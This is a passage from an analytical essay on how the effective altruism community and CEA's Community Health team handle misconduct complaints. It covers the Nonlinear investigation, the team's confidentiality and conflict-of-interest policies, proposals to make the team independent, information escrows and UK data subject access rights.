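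The founders asked for a week to assemble their evidence, and Lightcone refused. Spencer Greenberg, a longtime member of the community, saw a draft the day before publication and warned that it contained falsehoods. Pace corrected some of them. Two hours before the deadline, Greenberg sent messages that cast doubt on another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change it. The founders eventually threatened to sue for defamation if they weren't given the week. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone argued that the threat was intimidation and a reason to publish everything at once.

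It is hard to see why Lightcone couldn't wait the week. It had already taken six months, and it could have set a new date and promised to publish then whatever happened. Waiting carried some risk for the sources, because the founders now knew about the post and would have had longer to pressure them. But according to TracingWoodgrains, the lawsuit threat came at the end of several increasingly urgent days, so it doesn't explain why Lightcone initially turned down the request.

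Pace's notice about negative information was honest, and many readers seem to have given him credit for it. TracingWoodgrains objected that the same readers would have taken such a notice in a newspaper as an admission of bias. Readers also couldn't tell from the notice which claims would hold up once the founders produced their records. They could discount every claim a little, but that is unfair to the founders when a claim is false and to the employees when it is true.

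Publication gave Nonlinear a list of specific claims it could answer, which it never got from the rumours. But its answer came three months after the accusations, and many people had made up their minds by then.

### Is the team better than a whisper network?

Pace also criticized the Community Health team in his closing notes. He called it "an institutionalized whisper network" to which many people give sensitive information that it mostly can't use. He wrote that when it does use the information, it follows no procedure that anyone can inspect. Four of his interviewees had spoken to him only on condition that he share nothing with the team, and some of them expected sharing information to hurt their chances of funding. He thought the world would probably be better if CEA disbanded the team, because people wrongly assumed it would protect them from bullies.

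At least one commenter went further and said they had told people for years to avoid every formal process in the community, especially this team. The commenter assumed that the staff were mostly well-meaning, but thought that official processes tend to come under the control of bad actors or, more often, people aligned with power and money.

Chana Messinger, a manager on the team, denied that the team rarely used what it knew. Messinger agreed that it was not the police and said it did not see pursuing justice as its mission. The team seldom published findings because publishing takes so long, as Pace had discovered, and because people often ask for confidentiality. Messinger did not think the danger of a false sense of security outweighed the good the team did.

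Pace's own example supports part of this reply. CEA had heard the complaints about Nonlinear and acted on them by not inviting it to present at conferences. But Nonlinear had no chance to answer the complaints before that happened, which supports the other half of Pace's criticism.

Nobody outside the team can tell how well it usually handles cases. One commenter observed that people may hear about a case the team handles badly but almost never about one it handles well, since handling a case well partly means keeping it private. Pace replied that the failures are "profoundly censored" too, and favoured surveying people about how much they trust the team. The Cotton-Barratt case became public only because a woman spoke to a journalist, so other similar mistakes may not have become public.

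The Cotton-Barratt case embarrassed the team, but it also gives some support to the therapist's view that whisper networks would continue without the team and be no better. Two boards could hire a law firm to question Wise, publish her mistakes and order changes, which no one can do with a chain of friends.

Another commenter knew someone who ran a whisper network in one local community, and trusted that person more than CEA because their only motive was to keep their friends and community safe. CEA also has to consider its own interests and those of the wider movement. The commenter still wanted to keep CEA's team, because a newcomer would have no idea how to find the trusted local person. They suggested being more open about the team's limits and having several overlapping networks, so that people who distrust one can go to another.

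Johnson (2025), who teaches women's and gender studies at Iowa State University, gives a reason why the local version might work better. Johnson argues that whisper networks succeed because the people giving and receiving a warning share a language and a culture, and so know how to interpret it. A grantmaker who gets a one-line summary from another country has much less of that context. Pace had none at the start and needed months to make up for the lack.

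### Should the process stay hidden?

*Illegibility As Defense*, an undated blog essay, argues the opposite, that secrecy is a large part of what makes these networks useful. It concedes that whisper networks have no jury, no visible procedure and no chance for the accused to answer. But it argues that repeat abusers have every reason to learn who is trusted, where complaints go and how much evidence it takes to get thrown out, and can then win over the right people or discredit an accuser early. It also argues that public accusations are easy to punish, and that abusers can't manipulate a network if nobody can map it.

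The essay's main analogy is a party game in which a hidden evil team tries to deceive the good team. The good players also hide what they know, because anything they say openly helps the evil team. The essay's one real example is a man who, as the author understands it, won protectors and delayed his expulsion from a community for longer than he should have. The author was not there at the time, and describes the essay's evidence as slight and mostly fictional.

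The mechanism is still believable, because people do learn to stay just inside a published rule. But secrecy protects false claims as much as true ones. A rival for a grant, or a former partner with a grudge, can pass on a story that nobody will trace. Good players of the party game eventually find out who was lying, but someone who turns down an applicant because of a false rumour usually doesn't. The author partly concedes this, calling secrecy morally neutral and accepting that some hidden networks would be better exposed.

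Secrecy can also fail to keep information from the person a complaint is about. Cotton-Barratt knew about the 2021 complaint, was friends with the person handling it, and told her about some of the later incidents. After the TIME article, he and Wise agreed that she would work out whether to reveal his identity to others at the two charities. He knew much more about how the team was handling his case than most of the people responsible for overseeing it.

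## Which reforms have been proposed, and which have been adopted?

Since 2023, CEA has done a fair amount to reassure people who bring it complaints and to prevent any staff member from handling a serious case alone. It has done much less for the people those complaints are about. The Community Health team is still part of CEA, despite several proposals to make it more independent.

### The 2024 confidentiality policy

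The Centre for Effective Altruism's confidentiality policy took effect on 11 August 2024. Under the policy, when someone reports something, the team typically talks with them about what they want to happen next. The person can ask a staff member to keep identifying details from the rest of the team, or let the team discuss the report but not share it outside the team. They can insist that the other party never learns they made the report, or let the team pass on a summary of the type of concern. They can also ask for particular steps, or ask the team to do nothing unless somebody else complains.

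If a person wants a lot of secrecy, the team sometimes can't act, because doing so would require further investigation or let the accused guess who spoke. The team may then ask for permission to do more, but it accepts a refusal. CEA admits that some of its past mistakes with confidential information happened because staff never discussed what the person expected, so discussing this early is a sensible fix.

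There are exceptions. If several people describe the same situation and only some want secrecy, the team may share what the others told it. It may also warn someone it thinks is in serious danger, or alert the authorities. It had done so once between 2015 and August 2024. The law may require it to disclose information to, for example, a court or a charity regulator. Because CEA was then a project of Effective Ventures, the team might also have to tell colleagues there about misconduct at a conference, misconduct against staff, or a possible crime or other serious misconduct by anyone "associated with effective altruism".

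That last exception could cover most of the complaints people are most nervous about making. CEA says its lawyers very rarely ask for identifying details when the team describes a case to them. But if the accused worked or volunteered for Effective Ventures, the charity might discipline them even if the person who complained did not want that. CEA therefore let people check whether someone worked there by emailing the name to an assistant, along with a few decoy names if they liked, before deciding how much to tell a caseworker.

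A woman with a complaint about a trustee, like the one who went to Wise about Cotton-Barratt in 2021, could now find out before making it that it might be passed on to others. Steve gains very little, because his accusers can still stop the team from telling him anything, though he might hear more if one of them were willing to share details.

People still complain when they learn that the team has discussed them. *Contact people for the EA community*, by Wise, Low and Darnell, explains how to reach the team and what it may do. In a comment below it, a reader alleged that the team had speculated about them with members of a national group and never contacted them. The reader said this had set back their work in effective altruism for quite some time, and wanted staff who collect opinions about a person to tell that person. A team member apologised for the bad experience and pointed to the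 limits that confidentiality imposes.

### What people tell the team about themselves

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) uses made-up cases to illustrate its rule on unflattering information. Gloria tells the team privately that she has had to leave several jobs abruptly because of her mental health. When she later applies for a job at CEA, the team doesn't tell the hiring manager. Ben admits that he deliberately gave false information on a grant application to another organisation. The team talks to him but does nothing else, because he is its only source. If Ben's coworker later reports the same thing, the team feels freer to act, for instance by keeping Ben out of its conferences.

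The exceptions are the same as in the confidentiality policy. The most common are possible crimes, physical danger, and matters involving CEA's staff or spaces. The team also might not keep quiet about someone who threatens it or deliberately gives it false information.

Gloria's case addresses much of Linsefors's worry about confiding in someone who advises funders. The team can't pass on the fact, and if it follows the rule in spirit, it also won't make a lukewarm remark based on the fact, though nobody outside could check that. Ben's case shows a drawback of the rule, which is that the next funder he applies to won't hear that he lied to the last one. This is probably acceptable, because without the rule Ben would have kept quiet and the funder would be no better off.

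The rule offers less protection to people who make a bad impression while reporting someone else. In the comments on the EV boards' findings, a reader asked whether the team had ever advised employers against someone only because that person had seemed unstable when making a complaint. The team replied that it did not want to discourage reports but could not promise never to act against people who make them, because two people often complain about each other and it did not want to favour whoever came first. This is reasonable, but the reader pointed out that it doesn't settle cases where nobody else has complained, and asked again.

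### Changes to casework and conflicts of interest

The Effective Ventures boards ordered the team to write formal policies on conflicts of interest and on when to take a case to someone more senior. Messinger, who had overseen the team's own review, described further changes. More than one person now sees most cases, especially those involving someone powerful. The team is more willing to contact people for more information. It was also building a system to alert staff when different caseworkers received complaints about the same person. When it tells someone to change their behaviour, it is more explicit and no longer assumes they have understood.

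As an example of the new approach, Wise described a difficult case in which two staff members wrote up their questions and proposals separately before comparing notes. The team has also sometimes removed names from a case so that whoever recommends a response does not know who it is about.

These changes directly address what went wrong in the Cotton-Barratt case. A colleague who isn't friends with the accused would be more likely to notice a pattern, and the alerts would help if the reports went to different people. But the changes do less for someone who is wrongly accused, because a second caseworker who reads the same one-sided account can easily make the same mistake as the first. The only evidence that the changes work is the team's own description. Messinger guessed that much of the improvement would come from staff reflecting on the case, which is even harder for outsiders to assess.

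Under CEA's current rules, a team member has a conflict of interest in cases involving a close friend, a housemate, a current or former partner, or anyone who has personally funded them. A similar tie through the team member's spouse or close relative may also count. The team tries to hand such cases to a colleague, so Wise would no longer be expected to handle a complaint about a friend.

That doesn't work if the accused has power over the whole team. CEA lists the leaders of Effective Ventures, anyone above the team in its reporting chain, and major funders who control its money. In those cases the team talks to CEA's leadership or lawyers about alternatives, such as paying for an outside second opinion. Messinger had earlier hoped to get an independent view from outside Effective Ventures each time, but warned that a suitable person might not always be willing. The weakness is that CEA's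 leaders may help decide whether an outsider examines a complaint about one of them. The list also leaves out ordinary colleagues at EA Funds, although CEA's general staff policy may cover them.

### Separating casework from funding

The mentor who objected to the team's dealings with community builders also proposed removing from the team anyone who advised EA Funds. Another critic proposed letting the team contact funders only about problems with people's conduct. Completely separating the team from funders would deprive grantmakers of warnings they say are useful.

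EA Funds kept its advisers at the time, and its later merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was a move in the opposite direction. According to CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*, EA Funds is also taking over the evaluation of grants to professional city and national groups from CEA's Groups team in 2026. This separates funding those groups from supporting them a little more, though both jobs remain inside CEA.

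### Professional staff

The same mentor wanted the team to hire credentialed specialists in human resources (HR) and mental health. Wise is a licensed social worker who has worked in psychiatric care and domestic violence services, though she does not act as a social worker at CEA. Low has a doctorate in physics and used to be a teacher, while Charlotte Darnell came from CEA's events team. Experience in community building is useful for this work, but it does not teach people how to investigate a disputed accusation. Specialists would cost more and might know less about the community. For its review of the Cotton-Barratt case, the team instead consulted seven outside professionals from HR, law and related fields.

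CEA has since hired an experienced HR manager for its own staff, after another failure. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026), a former employee describes a document in which a colleague wrote about intimate details of her life. Several senior leaders received it. She learned of it only because one recipient told her informally, and nobody acted for about nine months. Two outside reviews found that it amounted to harassment, the second specifically to sexual harassment. By her account, the colleague said he had been exploring whether to keep working at CEA. CEA's chief executive, Zach Robinson, replied that HR had received the document as a complaint about a colleague's behaviour and that staff had focused too narrowly on that complaint. He apologised and accepted that CEA had made serious mistakes.

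She doubts that new policies will help, because the people who were supposed to receive reports of harassment had the document. Robinson also thought standard HR training would not be enough. Their doubts apply to the Community Health team's reforms as well, since a rule about when to take a case further is useless if nobody recognises that they have a case.

### Independent contacts, or an independent team

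After the TIME article, one reader proposed paying contact people who were independent of CEA's parent charity. A team member saw some merit in this, but worried that separate contacts would make patterns harder to spot and that the team would have to vouch for people whose work it couldn't observe. Contacts paid by the team would also not be fully independent. Another commenter thought outsiders would be most useful when the accused was a friend of everyone on the team or senior to it. CEA now points people to groups such as EA Germany and EA NYC, which have their own contact people. These contacts help with local problems but probably not with complaints about CEA's leaders.

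In *Two things that I think could make the community better* (2023), a former CEA contractor made the more ambitious proposal to move the whole team out of CEA. The team would begin as a project hosted by Effective Ventures or Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and become independent once it could raise money and run its own operations. The contractor thought people who had fallen out with CEA would then trust the team more. CEA would also have to request information about job applicants formally, instead of staff just asking a colleague in the office.

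The main drawback is that the new body would need money and staff. It would also lose the standing that comes with CEA's name, and might share information with CEA less efficiently. The contractor acknowledged having no data on how many people held the worries described in the post. The team said in 2023 that it was considering leaving CEA, but it is still part of the organization.

The former employee's case gives the proposal some support. She had contacted the Community Health team about the document, and she believes it tried to step in but CEA told it to stay out of an HR matter. CEA could not have given that order to a separate organisation. But it could have refused to show outsiders the document or let them interview its staff, so independence would have helped only if CEA had also cooperated.

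### Extending the work to AI safety

In its 2023 update, *Community Health & Special Projects*, the team considered shifting more of its effort to AI safety, where it might receive and investigate concerns about individuals much as it already did in effective altruism. A team member explained that the field was possibly very important, involved an unusual amount of money and power, and had many new organisations that could repeat old mistakes. Some people in the field had also asked for more attention.

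The team member admitted that the team had "fewer levers" in AI safety. It could keep someone out of EA Global, but much of the field's activity takes place at events and employers that CEA doesn't control. The team member hoped that the overlap between the two communities and people's interest in advice would partly make up for this.

One commenter feared that a single controversial decision would damage the reputations of both communities, and thought a committee that coordinated the AI safety field should handle its casework, but no such committee existed. Another expected effective altruism to be blamed for misconduct it had little power to prevent, and wanted any AI safety casework to be even further removed from the movement than an independent Community Health team would be. A separate body makes sense for people who work in AI safety and have no connection to effective altruism, but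 it would have even less influence at first, because employers and conferences would have to agree to listen to it.

The idea doesn't seem to have led to anything beyond the team's existing work. CEA's current description of the team's purpose mentions only the health of the effective altruism community, and in 2025 the team went back to its old, shorter name. The team is still more interested in reports about people who are active in several parts of effective altruism "or related fields", which would include many AI safety researchers.

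At least one AI safety organisation, the campaign group PauseAI, has published its own process. Under its *Sexual Harassment Policy*, a safeguarding contact acknowledges a report within three working days and may impose temporary restrictions, which do not imply guilt. In a formal complaint, the contact speaks to both sides and any witnesses. If formal action is needed, the accused gets a summary of the allegations and a chance to respond. PauseAI warns people who report that it can't always keep them anonymous, and that it may continue a case after they withdraw if it thinks others are at risk.

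These rules would have helped Steve, but his accusers might never have come forward under them. PauseAI's process covers only its own community, so it would not help a researcher if acquaintances quietly warned employers about them. The policy sends appeals and complaints about senior leaders to an external adviser or board contact, but lists that person as "to be confirmed".

### Holding a report until there is a second one

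In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a different way to collect scattered reports. A person deposits a complaint with an intermediary, which keeps it sealed until someone else names the same individual. Nobody has to be the first to make an open accusation, and the accused faces no consequences from a single report.

The nonprofit Callisto began offering a system of this kind to American universities in 2015. Survivors of sexual assault could save a dated account and have it released only if another user named the same person. According to Callisto, students who used its site were much more likely to come forward than survivors in general. But students who seek out a reporting site were probably more inclined to come forward already, so the comparison can't show how much the system itself achieved.

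Suppose someone has mistreated four people, and each has a 10% chance of complaining openly. The chance that at least one complains is 34%. If an escrow raises each person's chance of reporting to 30%, the chance that at least two report is 35%. The problem is about as likely to be discovered, but whoever opens the reports has at least two accounts to compare. However, there is also a 41% chance that exactly one person files a report, which then stays sealed.

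The Community Health team already does something similar by hand. Wise and colleagues give the fictionalised example of Aisha, who found some of James's comments sexist but put them down to cluelessness. She wanted the team to act only if others complained, and nobody did, so it took no action. In a true escrow, the staff would not have known about James, so Aisha's report could not have influenced what they told a funder about him. Unlike a sealed system, though, the team can act at once if a report describes something dangerous.

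An escrow that holds a complaint until another one matches it is a poor fit for a single very serious incident. Two friends who have agreed on a false story would also produce a match, just as two independent witnesses would. Someone who suspects a complaint against them could file a fake report about themselves to see whether it matches. An operator can make false reports harder to file by checking identities and asking for first-hand accounts, but somebody still has to investigate after a match and hear from the accused.

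### The right to see what an organisation holds

UK data protection law already lets people request some of what organisations have recorded about them. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has published guidance for employers on these requests. Hogan Lovells' *Revealing UK ICO guidance on employee subject access requests* explains that a worker can make one in writing, aloud or on social media, as long as it is clear that they want their personal information.

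Informal references are among the hardest records to get through a data subject access request. Slaughter and May's *New guidance for employers on data subject access requests* notes an exemption for confidential references that an employer has given or received. Previously, *Schedule 7 Miscellaneous exemptions* of the Data Protection Act 1998 exempted only the organisation that gave the reference, so an applicant could still request it from the organisation that received it. SCVO's *Data protection references* confirms that both can now refuse. It is less clear whether an opinion given to a grantmaker counts as an employment reference.

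A complaint to the Community Health team is not clearly a reference either, but other exemptions may protect it. According to DAC Beachcroft's account of the guidance, an employer can withhold a witness statement from a disciplinary case if the witness expected confidentiality and blacking out details would not hide their identity. Employers must decide this case by case and, Slaughter and May add, document their reasons. If the same reasoning applies to complaints from the community, Steve might receive the emails in which staff discussed his conference application, with details identifying his accusers removed, and he could still learn more from them than Wise was able to tell him.

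The former CEA employee has tried this route. She had seen only a summary of the document about her, so she asked for everything CEA held on her. She hoped to have it all by the legal deadline of 8 March 2026, but has not said in the discussion below her post whether it arrived. Even a complete answer would contain only what someone had recorded, and many informal references are phone calls.
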